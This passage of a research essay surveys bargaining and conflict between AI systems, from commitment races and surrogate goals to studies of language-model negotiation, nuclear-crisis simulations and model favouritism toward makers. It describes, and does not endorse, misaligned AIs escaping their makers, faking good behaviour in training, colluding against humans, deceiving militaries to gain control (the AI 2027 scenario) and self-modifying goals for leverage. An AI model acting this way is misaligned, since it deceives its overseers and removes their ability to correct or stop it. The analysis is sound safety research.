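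This is surprising because an AI normally has a reason to protect its goals. A version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. A small change can be an exception if rivals can see it and respond to it, so an AI could reason its way into conflict-prone preferences even if nothing in its training rewarded spite. But if B can't see A's goals, the change only makes A more likely to fight. And if B makes the same change to itself, both stand firm and get 10 each.

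The same ability could help keep the peace. If B gave itself a desire to keep its promises, and A could verify this, A would have less reason to start a preventive war. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that AIs in very competitive environments might even converge on nearly the same goals, because those goals would have the best effect on how other agents behave. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that other agents can at least partly see an AI's goals.

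### Making failure less destructive

An AI can also change its goals to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. It can adopt a surrogate goal, a new concern for rivals to threaten instead of something it originally valued. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

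In the earlier example, A threatened to wreck 30 of B's data centres. Suppose B hands over to a successor that cares about data centres as much as B did, but would hate A printing a certain number on a billion sheets of paper as much as losing those 30. If the printing would use resources worth 4 data centres to A, threatening to print is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 to A, slightly more than the 5.5 from its original threat, so A threatens to print instead. The successor gives in as often as B would have, but when it refuses, A and B together lose the equivalent of 4 data centres instead of 35, judged by their original goals.

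This works only if the successor gives in to the new threat as readily as to the old one. If it ignored threats to print, A would go back to threatening the data centres.

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. A and B can benefit from such a change without agreeing on a fair division. The simulated war described earlier is another example, provided A and B make the same demands as before and use the simulation only when those demands clash. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

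*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can verify afterwards. In one approach that DiGiovanni describes, the agents agree how each result of a substitute game will settle the real dispute, then play that game.

Agents can also commit in layers. The first layer is an agent's ordinary demand. The second applies only if the demands clash and the rival also has a second layer. Each side then proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. If both have a second layer, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fight for control without the device.

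Making a clash less damaging can leave both sides worse off by encouraging them to demand more. In the data-centre version of Chicken, suppose neither side can see what the other has chosen. In one equilibrium, each stands firm half the time and gets 40 on average. Now suppose they agree that a clash will leave them with 30 each instead of 10. If they still stand firm half the time, their average rises to 45. But standing firm now gets each side at least as much as yielding, and more if the other side yields. If both respond by always standing firm, they get 30 each, less than the 40 they averaged before the agreement.

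A safe Pareto improvement is therefore safe only if it doesn't change what the agents demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate in this way, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. One condition concerns what the agents believe about each other. If A offers the less destructive outcome only when B hasn't raised its demand in response to the offer, B has little reason to raise it, and A shouldn't expect it to.

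But to apply this condition, A has to verify what B would have demanded in a situation that never occurred, and more than one such situation could be used for comparison. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part in the scheme, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the rival wouldn't. Whether the scheme has changed this agent's demand depends on which of these situations is used, and the agenda leaves open which is right.

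The two sides might also insist on different schemes. If A will accept only a simulated war and B will accept only a coin toss, they fight a real war. They can reduce this risk if each offers a range of acceptable outcomes.

DiGiovanni expects that capable AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by humans, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed every human, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni also reports that current models reason poorly about these methods, even when given a lot of background, though this is an informal impression and the agenda's planned tests would provide better evidence.

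An AI might also have to commit to a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining decision. If B sets its demands while expecting any threats to target its successor's surrogate goal instead of what B values, B has little to lose from a clash and may demand too much. So even an AI that only wanted to make conflict less destructive could have a reason to commit early.

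## How far trained AI agents fall short of ideal bargainers

So far we have assumed that A and B reason perfectly and always take the action with the highest expected utility. Training real AI systems reinforces whatever behaviour scores well on the training tasks, so a system could be excellent at designing chips and still misjudge its chance of winning a war.

### How well language models bargain

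Even ideal bargainers can miss good deals when they have private information. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and neither is sure that a profitable price exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains. A fair test therefore compares trained agents with ideal agents that also don't know each other's valuations.

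In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared AI agents with a computed equilibrium for bargaining between a buyer who has private information about demand and a seller who doesn't. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over a quantity and a payment. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. This delay lost them 21–34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how patient the agents were supposed to be.

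This suggests that complete failure to agree may be rare. Three rounds of bargaining between AI systems might take only seconds, so the delay would matter to A and B mainly if one of them could gain by attacking during the talks.

In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents haggled over a good that was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Two copies of GPT-5.1, limited to four messages, failed to agree 30 per cent of the time, although both had information showing that a profitable price existed. When each had the other's exact valuation, the failure rate fell to 6.7 per cent.

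But the deals also became much more lopsided. Whoever sent the first message could also make the last offer, and standard theory predicts that this agent will take nearly everything, because the other agent gets nothing if it refuses. With exact valuations and six messages, two copies of Grok 4.7 always agreed. The seller got 98.7 per cent of the gains when it went first and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. Models that split the gains evenly were further from what the theory predicts.

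More information hurt results most in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and could not revise it. The table shows the share of the possible gains they achieved.

| Model | Agents know only how the valuations rank | Agents know the exact valuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
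| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose a good is worth 80 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. If the buyer offers 55 and the seller asks for 65, they don't trade, although any price between 40 and 80 would benefit both. Knowing the exact valuations led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Such demands are a small version of incompatible commitments, and they arose without any private information.

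The experiment can't show how these models would behave if failure meant war. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own gains, and a missed trade left both sides no worse off. Some models might demand less if they had more to lose, since several grew more cautious as the stakes rose in tests of risk preferences.

### Overconfidence about winning

If A and B both overestimate their own strength, they can go to war even when neither has any secrets. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates between ten language models, in which each debater bet privately on its chance of winning. On average, the models put their own chance at 72.9 per cent before hearing the other side and 83.3 per cent by the end. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75 per cent chance.

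Suppose A and B are equally strong and each would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If they were as overconfident as these debaters, no division would satisfy both.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Least each side accepts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 72.9% (start of the debate) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 83.3% (end of the debate) | 0.73 | 1.47 |

Even at the first level of overconfidence, war would have to destroy about 46 per cent of the prize before they could settle.

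Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent. Their average estimate still rose from 50 to 57.1 per cent during the debate. If A and B were equally overconfident, each would accept 0.47, so they could still agree. A shared forecast could therefore prevent a war, but A and B would both have to trust it. That is much harder when the odds are less obvious than in a debate between copies.

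A policy debate is very different from a war, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. They may also have bet high because debaters in their training text usually sound confident. College debaters in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite were overconfident too, putting their chance of winning at 65 per cent on average.

### Biased ideas of fairness and first offers

People often find a division fairer when it favours them, and language models learn from text that people wrote. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this bias by making models recipients of the resources they were dividing. The models favoured themselves in some cases and sacrificed their own share in others.

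The first habit is the dangerous one, because it could leave A and B with incompatible demands, as the two fairness standards did.

An agent may also use the language of fairness as a tactic. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected and secured a more even deal. We can't tell from the wording whether GPT-5.1 was biased or bluffing.

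Another human bias is anchoring, in which the first number mentioned influences the final decision too much. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model bargain over an item that cost the seller 20–40 units and was worth 60–80 to the buyer. The correlation between the first price and the final price (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

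Even an ideal buyer might use the first price to estimate the seller's costs, but buyers could learn little from it here because sellers with very different costs often opened with the same round number, especially 50. If B gave too much weight to the first price, A could gain by opening with an extreme demand. If both agents did this, they would start further apart.

### Inconsistent preferences

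The bargaining model assumes that B has a fixed limit on what it will accept, but trained agents sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Some of these losing contracts may have been the result of arithmetic errors.

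Wording can also change what a model prefers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites research in which models made different value judgements in Arabic and in English. Suppose B rejects a treaty when told it must "give up 60 data centres" but accepts the same treaty when told it can "keep 40". If A had a copy of B, it could try thousands of wordings until the copy agreed to keep only 10. The real B might then sign a treaty that left it worse off than war, and break it as soon as it put the terms to itself differently.

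### Misreading an opponent in a nuclear crisis

Models newer than those in Rivera and colleagues' 2024 crisis simulations have planned more elaborately, with worrying results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

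In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated slightly less extreme choices.

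The models often predicted each other well but made serious mistakes near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. So for A and B, a rival's long record of restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose everything. But this doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had inconsistent preferences, since an ideal agent might also take more risks with one turn left. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate.

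The simulation also pushed the models towards conflict. Payne had them play leaders, some of whom were inclined to take risks, and in some games he told one side that it might not get another chance. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the models had little reason to settle. They weren't shown to have any lasting goals at stake, and they had no real cities to lose in a nuclear war. The results show that the models can plan and justify escalation, but not that they would start a war for reasons of their own.

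### Attacking or waiting

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each agent's outcomes ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from attacking alone (the best) to being attacked without attacking (the worst). Chupilkin ran each version of the game 20 times with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

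| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Ideal agents would also fight in the ten-period games, so the wars there don't show that the models reasoned badly. In the last period, an agent gains by attacking, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so they know that keeping the peace in the ninth period won't prevent war in the tenth, and they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so ideal agents would attack in the first. The models kept the peace for an average of 1.7 periods.

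Messages helped even though they weren't binding, perhaps because each agent would rather keep the peace if it expected the other to. But the ranking didn't show how much better one outcome was than another, so we can't calculate how often ideal agents would have fought in the games of unknown length. The agents also couldn't offer each other a share of anything. We learn more from the experiment about mutual fear than about why bargaining fails.

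### Promises that software enforces

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could solve a commitment problem by writing their own contracts. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each has plenty of chips in its own colour and none in the other's. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

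In one version, the players promise to pay for each other's moves later. If Red pays for Blue first, Blue can save a chip by breaking its promise, which may leave Red stranded. The contracts prevent this by transferring the chips automatically, and a player that can't pay scores zero.

Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, cooperated better with contracts than with ordinary trading. But they did poorly on boards where Red could finish alone and Blue needed help, even though both could still gain. For example, suppose Red can get 70 points alone and Blue can't finish without two red chips. If Red sells Blue those chips for four blue ones, Red ends up with 80 points and Blue with 60.

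This experiment provides little evidence about whether A and B could keep their promises, because the game's software enforced the contracts and a separate model interpreted what the players had agreed.

### Unfamiliar partners and exploitable habits

Many experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, so they can miss habits that work only with familiar partners. In Liang and Xu's study, buyers bargaining with copies of themselves got an average of 70 per cent of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. If a Qwen buyer insisted on its usual 70 per cent and an OpenAI seller insisted on its usual 60 per cent, together they would demand 130 per cent of the gains.

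In practice, the models usually adjusted. Models from different companies split the gains differently depending on which one was selling, but almost all negotiations in the study still ended in agreement. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to models from other companies. A poor fit between two agents' habits may therefore lead to exploitation more often than deadlock, at least over sales contracts.

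A simple rule for deciding whom to trust can also be exploited. If B trusts anyone who keeps small promises, A can keep small promises to win B's trust and then break a big one. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, it was more aggressive than announced in 60–70 per cent of its actions. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but failed to adapt.

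### Whether general skill brings bargaining skill

More capable models avoid some bargaining mistakes. In Liang and Xu's study, the strongest models never accepted a contract that lost money, and they captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains before counting delay, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that a model trained to reason at length was less prone to anchoring.

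Other faults don't follow this pattern. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size or its scores on standard tests. Ríos and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did similarly well on general tests but very differently in bargaining. They also found that leading models settled into different strategies.

The gap between trained AI agents and ideal bargainers may depend on how easily the agents can check their mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents do best at work such as programming, where software can check the results and errors appear quickly. An AI can easily check whether a contract loses money, but it is much harder to find out whether a rival was bluffing.

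Commitment races are also unlike most training tasks. A programmer nearly always benefits from learning more before acting, but an agent in a commitment race may have to yield because it has learned what its rival did. An AI could become very good at science without learning to handle that situation.

### Faults that help keep the peace

An agent that reasons badly isn't necessarily more warlike. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory. Payne suspects that training rewarded the model for avoiding harmful answers, but can't confirm this without access to the training. If A and B were both this reluctant to escalate, they might stay at peace even when an ideal agent would attack.

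Several other faults could help:

- An AI might prefer doing nothing to acting, even when acting would lead to a better result. Ríos and colleagues cite a study by Cheung and colleagues that found this bias in language models facing ethical dilemmas. It could discourage a preventive war.
- An AI might be too eager to agree. In the first bargaining example, war was worth 0.3 of the prize to B. If B mistakenly accepted 0.2, it would lose out but avoid a war.
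- Two AIs might share a fondness for round numbers. If both found an even split natural, they would be less likely to make incompatible demands.
- An AI might refuse to make threats even when they would pay on average. It would then never have to carry one out.

These habits are safest when both sides have them. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's rivals escalated because they expected it to hold back. If 70 per cent of AIs were restrained and AIs were paired at random, both would be restrained in only 49 per cent of pairs. Misaligned AIs might be restrained less often than others, since something has gone wrong in their training.

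### Whether the faults will disappear in time

An optimist would expect competition to remove the costliest faults. Companies won't keep paying for a negotiator that loses money, and an AI can practise against copies of itself millions of times. It could also record its forecasts and correct them if it wins less often than it expects. Even agents that bargain badly could adopt procedures that require less skill. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents got much better results under formal matching rules than through free negotiation.

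But competition in business could reward habits that are dangerous in a war. Suppose a moderate negotiator earns 1 unit from each of 1,000 deals. A tougher one earns 1.1 units per deal but fails to reach agreement 2 per cent of the time, so it earns 980 × 1.1 = 1,078 units in total. Businesses would prefer the tougher negotiator. But if each failure led to a war in which it lost 10 units, its total would fall to 878, less than the moderate negotiator's 1,000. An ideal agent would become less demanding when failure meant war, while a trained one might stay as tough as it had been in business.

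An AI also can't learn by fighting many wars over most of the world's resources, because the first might destroy it. It would have to learn from simulations and smaller disputes. If it became able to attack power stations before it had learned to judge its rivals, it could start a war that a later version would have avoided.

Early mistakes could also outlast the systems that made them. As in a commitment race, an overconfident early version of A might bind its successors to a demand that B will never accept.

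One reply is that early systems will probably be bad at making binding commitments, as current ones are. A more capable successor might find a way out of an early system's foolish promise. That would be harder if the early system had set up automatic weapons outside its successor's control. Developers could cause a similar problem if they built in a rule against making concessions and later versions couldn't remove it.

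## Whether AI systems inherit their makers' rivalries

Developers could pass on a whole quarrel, as well as a rule against making concessions. Suppose country X built A, country Y built B, and the two countries have been enemies for decades. Both AIs then escape and stop serving anyone. They might still fight each other, for any of four reasons:

- Goals: X trained A to favour X over Y, and a distorted form of that preference survives.
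- Beliefs: A learned to expect attacks from Y, and now expects them from B.
- Position: A runs on machines in X, behind X's weapons, and B runs on machines in Y.
- Standing commitments: X and Y left behind weapons with orders to strike the other side, and the orders are still in force.

None of these requires A to care what happens to the people of X.

### Goals and beliefs from training

A rivalry between X and Y can survive in the goals of X's AI system, A, only if training gave A a preference about Y itself, and not just a habit of following X's instructions. That preference also has to survive whatever made A stop obeying. Suppose X trains A in thousands of war games and scores it by how many of Y's data centres it disables. X hopes that A will learn to protect X, but A might learn to like disabling Y's data centres instead. After escaping, A would no longer care about X's generals, but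 it would still want to disable the data centres. Y's AI system, B, runs in them, so A would treat B as a spiteful agent would.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), by Clifton and co-authors, discusses when spite might spread beyond its first target. An AI trained in several settings that reward harming an opponent may learn the simple rule of working out what any rival wants and frustrating it. If it instead learned a grudge only against machines in one country, a machine there might be able to escape the grudge by moving.

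They also argue that developers can foresee the spite that comes from rewarding AIs for beating each other, even without knowing what else the AIs will end up wanting. But developers would have to stop making the AIs compete before the AIs learned to fake good behaviour during training.

Beliefs can outlast loyalty more easily, because A has no reason to drop a belief it still thinks is true. Suppose A's training has convinced it that B is 60 per cent likely to attack. Under Schelling's payoffs for surprise attack, waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 to A and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so A attacks. At 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.85 and attacking 0.45, so A waits. An inherited belief can cause a war this way only if A applies what it learned about Y to B, even though B has abandoned Y too, and acts before gathering better evidence about B.

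Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained language models from scratch and had them choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. When about 1 per cent of the training text described AIs behaving well in similar situations, the rate fell to 9 per cent. When the added text described AIs behaving badly, it rose to 51 per cent.

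The good examples still helped after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The bad examples did no lasting harm, and the model trained on them ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. This suggests that hostile expectations might also fade in later training, but the experiment didn't include rival countries or their AIs.

### Position and standing orders

AI systems may inherit a conflict between their makers even if they don't care about the original quarrel. Suppose AI system A needs country X's power stations to run. Any missiles that country Y has aimed at those power stations then threaten A too, and if AI system B controls the missiles, A has a reason to fear B.

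Location matters only if A and B can't easily move. If each had half its copies in X and half in Y, neither could bomb a whole country without hitting its own copies. Location should also matter less for AIs from rival companies in one country, because those companies have no armies and may rent space in the same buildings. Their AIs could still compete for electricity.

Standing orders can cause a war that neither AI wants. Suppose government X has drones that will attack government Y's power stations if X's command centre goes silent. AI A cuts off the command centre to escape, and the drones attack. AI B loses half its electricity and blames A. Orders like these are especially dangerous because they take effect when a government loses control, and an AI takeover is one way for that to happen.

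This could lead to war only if A overlooks the drones or cannot stop them, and B retaliates before it learns what happened. A could warn B in advance, but B might suspect a trick.

### Why an escaped AI might drop the quarrel

A system misaligned enough to abandon X has no evident reason to stay hostile to X's enemies. If A's goal is to prove theorems, it makes no difference to A which country controls a data centre. This is a strong objection to the idea that A would inherit X's goals, because whatever destroyed A's loyalty to X could easily have destroyed its hostility to Y as well. The objection is much weaker against the other three reasons, which don't depend on loyalty.

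A and B might even have a common enemy, the humans who want to switch them off. Suppose a war between them would give humans a 30 per cent chance of regaining control and shutting both down. A's chance of winning everything would fall from 60 to 42 per cent, and B's from 40 to 28 per cent. If each also lost 0.1 of the prize by fighting, war would be worth 0.32 to A and 0.18 to B. The bargaining range for A's share would then widen from 0.5–0.7 to 0.32–0.82.

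*AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years, describes a deal of this kind. An American company builds an AI called Agent-4, whose goals come from whatever scored well in training. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats its maker's rules as an annoyance. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. Its goals are somewhat different and it distrusts Agent-5, but in 2028 the two agree to support each other against the humans.

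Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs argue the same about America in Beijing. Both countries give their AIs more control and arm rapidly. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which they will be replaced by a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The humans think it will serve America and China, but it serves a compromise between the American and Chinese AIs, which wanted to avoid fighting each other.

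In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials, and only the Chinese AI is misaligned. The Americans offer the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, and it accepts, making a deal with its maker's rival.

AI 2027 is a scenario, so the deal its AIs reach is not evidence that real AIs would reach one. The deal reflects an assumption that capable AIs would find one. The scenario also makes a deal easier, because Agent-4 learned its goals from research tasks rather than from war games against China, and no forgotten weapon goes off during the negotiations.

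The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* follows AIs from several rival American companies and one Chinese company. The story also shows why an AI might keep a human rivalry going without sharing it. A reader's comment on it suggests that an AI takes over its company's resources only once it has enough military power to stop anyone else from seizing them. Suppose A is X's AI, and B is the AI of X's rival, Y. Until A has that power, it needs X's soldiers. They would probably refuse to fight X for A's benefit, but they might willingly fight Y, so A has a reason to keep them afraid of Y. Unless A and B have a secret agreement, B can't easily tell whether A shares the rivalry or is pretending to.

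### Wars that neither maker wanted

An AI might abandon only part of what its maker wanted. Clifton and colleagues call a conflict unendorsed if the AI's human principal (the person or group it is supposed to serve) would not have endorsed it on reflection when they deployed the AI. If a country's leaders deliberately build an AI to conquer a rival and would still approve after careful thought, the war is endorsed, and making the AI more obedient would not prevent it. The definition refers to the time of deployment because an AI could later talk its principal into a war.

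Even AIs that sincerely try to serve their principals can start a war their principals would not endorse, but two things have to go wrong. First, an AI has to lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand its principal's views, such as how bad a war would be or how to approach a difficult negotiation. Second, the option of consulting the principal has to fail to prevent the war, perhaps because the AI thinks it has only seconds to respond.

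Suppose A and B still bargain on behalf of X and Y, but have only partly learned what their makers care about. A puts X's chance of winning a war at 70 per cent, and B puts it at 55 per cent. Each country's leaders would count the deaths of their citizens as a terrible loss, so they would put their country's losses from a war at 0.3 of the prize. The AIs count only the damage to industry, which is 0.05 of the prize for each side.

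| Whose view of the damage | Least X should accept | Most Y should concede | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders' | 0.40 | 0.85 | Yes |
| The AIs' | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |

Both rows use the AIs' forecasts, so the leaders would have settled despite the disagreement about who would win. The AIs fight because they kept their makers' claims to the prize but lost most of their makers' fear of war. Partial alignment may therefore be worse than none in this respect, since an AI that had stopped caring about X altogether would have no reason to press X's claims.

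### Mixed camps of humans and AIs

Barnett expects AIs to have conflicts among themselves, just as humans do. He thinks future wars between AIs, with humans on both sides, are at least as likely as wars between AIs and humans. He doesn't claim that the AIs would take sides in today's human conflicts. He also thinks the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace explains war better than different values do. He considers different values a poor explanation because agents who want different things can live together peacefully under the law.

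If he is right, a war between A and B could divide the people of both X and Y. Suppose A needs technicians to repair its power stations and offers good wages to anyone who will work for it, including people in Y. People in X who are afraid of A might ask B for protection.

This is very different from *AI 2027*, where the two AIs unite against everyone else. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on whether humans still have anything the AIs need, and on whether humans cooperate with each other. If X and Y distrust each other too much to act jointly, each may look for an AI ally. Their rivalry could then determine who sides with whom, even though neither AI inherited it.

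### Do language models favour their makers?

If AIs inherit loyalties through training, current models might already favour the companies that built them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed their own maker, after allowing for differences between models and between stories. On this measure, 1 would mean complete favouritism and 0 would mean none.

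The favouritism scores were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear evidence of favouritism. At each of the four companies whose models showed it, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

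A different test found no such favouritism in some of the same companies' models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models would lead to AGI by 2035, varying the company name attached to the post under discussion. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not change their estimates when the name was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when the name was Google.

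Tests on countries also give mixed results. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) described the same violation of international law twice, swapping which country was the aggressor. They gave seven models 5,600 such pairs in total, and another model scored from 0 to 15 how unequally the seven treated the two countries in each pair. All seven were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones.

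Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models treated hostile countries more unequally when one of them was China. Their scores for unequal treatment were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs that included China than on other hostile pairs. The gap was at most 0.55 for the other models, including one from the Chinese company MiniMax. Much of the Qwen models' overall unequal treatment came from rejecting a scenario as unrealistic for one country but not the other. The scores do not show which country benefited.

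*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tested four models for national bias using 722 records from the United Nations Security Council. In one test, models voted on behalf of each permanent member on 66 resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared these votes with the real ones. In another, models read a resolution that had passed, were told that a veto had blocked it, and had to guess who cast the veto. They named Russia disproportionately often. Across all the tests, the four models leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France. One was Alibaba's Qwen3, so a model's lean doesn't necessarily follow its maker's nationality.

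In the veto test, the models blamed a country for something it hadn't done, which is closer to an inherited belief than to an inherited goal. If A had the same habit, it might blame B for an accident.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an older test, came closer to a decision about war by having models recommend actions in foreign-policy crises. They often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The three most escalatory models were Alibaba's Qwen2, one from Meta and one from Google. As in Payne's crisis simulations, the models were advising or playing states and had nothing of their own at stake.

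### Bias in answers and lasting loyalty

A model that gives a biased answer may not make sacrifices for its maker, or even give the same answer to a differently worded question. In one part of *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers told four models from America, Russia and China to answer in French as a Chinese patriot. In disputes between Britain and China, all four sided with China at least 84 per cent of the time. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' agreement with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements in different languages, without giving the models a persona. When the researchers matched languages to countries, three models ranked the countries in broadly the same order. A model's apparent sympathies can therefore depend heavily on its assigned persona and the language it is using.

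Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this more directly by telling models that they were a competitor's product. The models matched pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two companies. The table shows how often their choices favoured their real maker.

| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
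| GPT-4o, OpenAI or Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI or Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google or OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google or Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% |

A single false sentence about a model's identity reversed its preference, almost completely for GPT-4o. When Lehr and colleagues told the models that they were Kingo, a product that doesn't exist, the models favoured the imaginary company that had supposedly built it. The preference also had a small effect on practical judgements. GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job applicant who praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini, but the order reversed when it was told it was Gemini.

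These models are now old, and a newer one might hold on to its identity more firmly. But the results look much more like a preference for whatever the model takes itself to be than loyalty to the company that trained it. An escaped AI with this preference would favour itself and perhaps its copies. That could still bring it into conflict with B, but it would not have inherited the rivalry from X.

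Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes of the favouritism they found. A company may have trained the model to favour it deliberately, or done so by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. Or the model may favour its maker strategically, because protecting the maker's reputation is useful to it. In the last case, the favouritism should disappear once the model no longer depends on its maker, while a trained habit might persist even after the model escaped its maker's control.

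A test for lasting loyalty would have to separate these possibilities. Researchers could let a model earn points for itself in a long negotiation, convince it that its maker could no longer reward or punish it, and see whether it still gave up points to help its maker or hurt its maker's rival. They would then repeat the test in other languages and under other names. If the model kept giving up points, that would be much better evidence of an inherited rivalry than praise for its maker.

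## Races to colonise space

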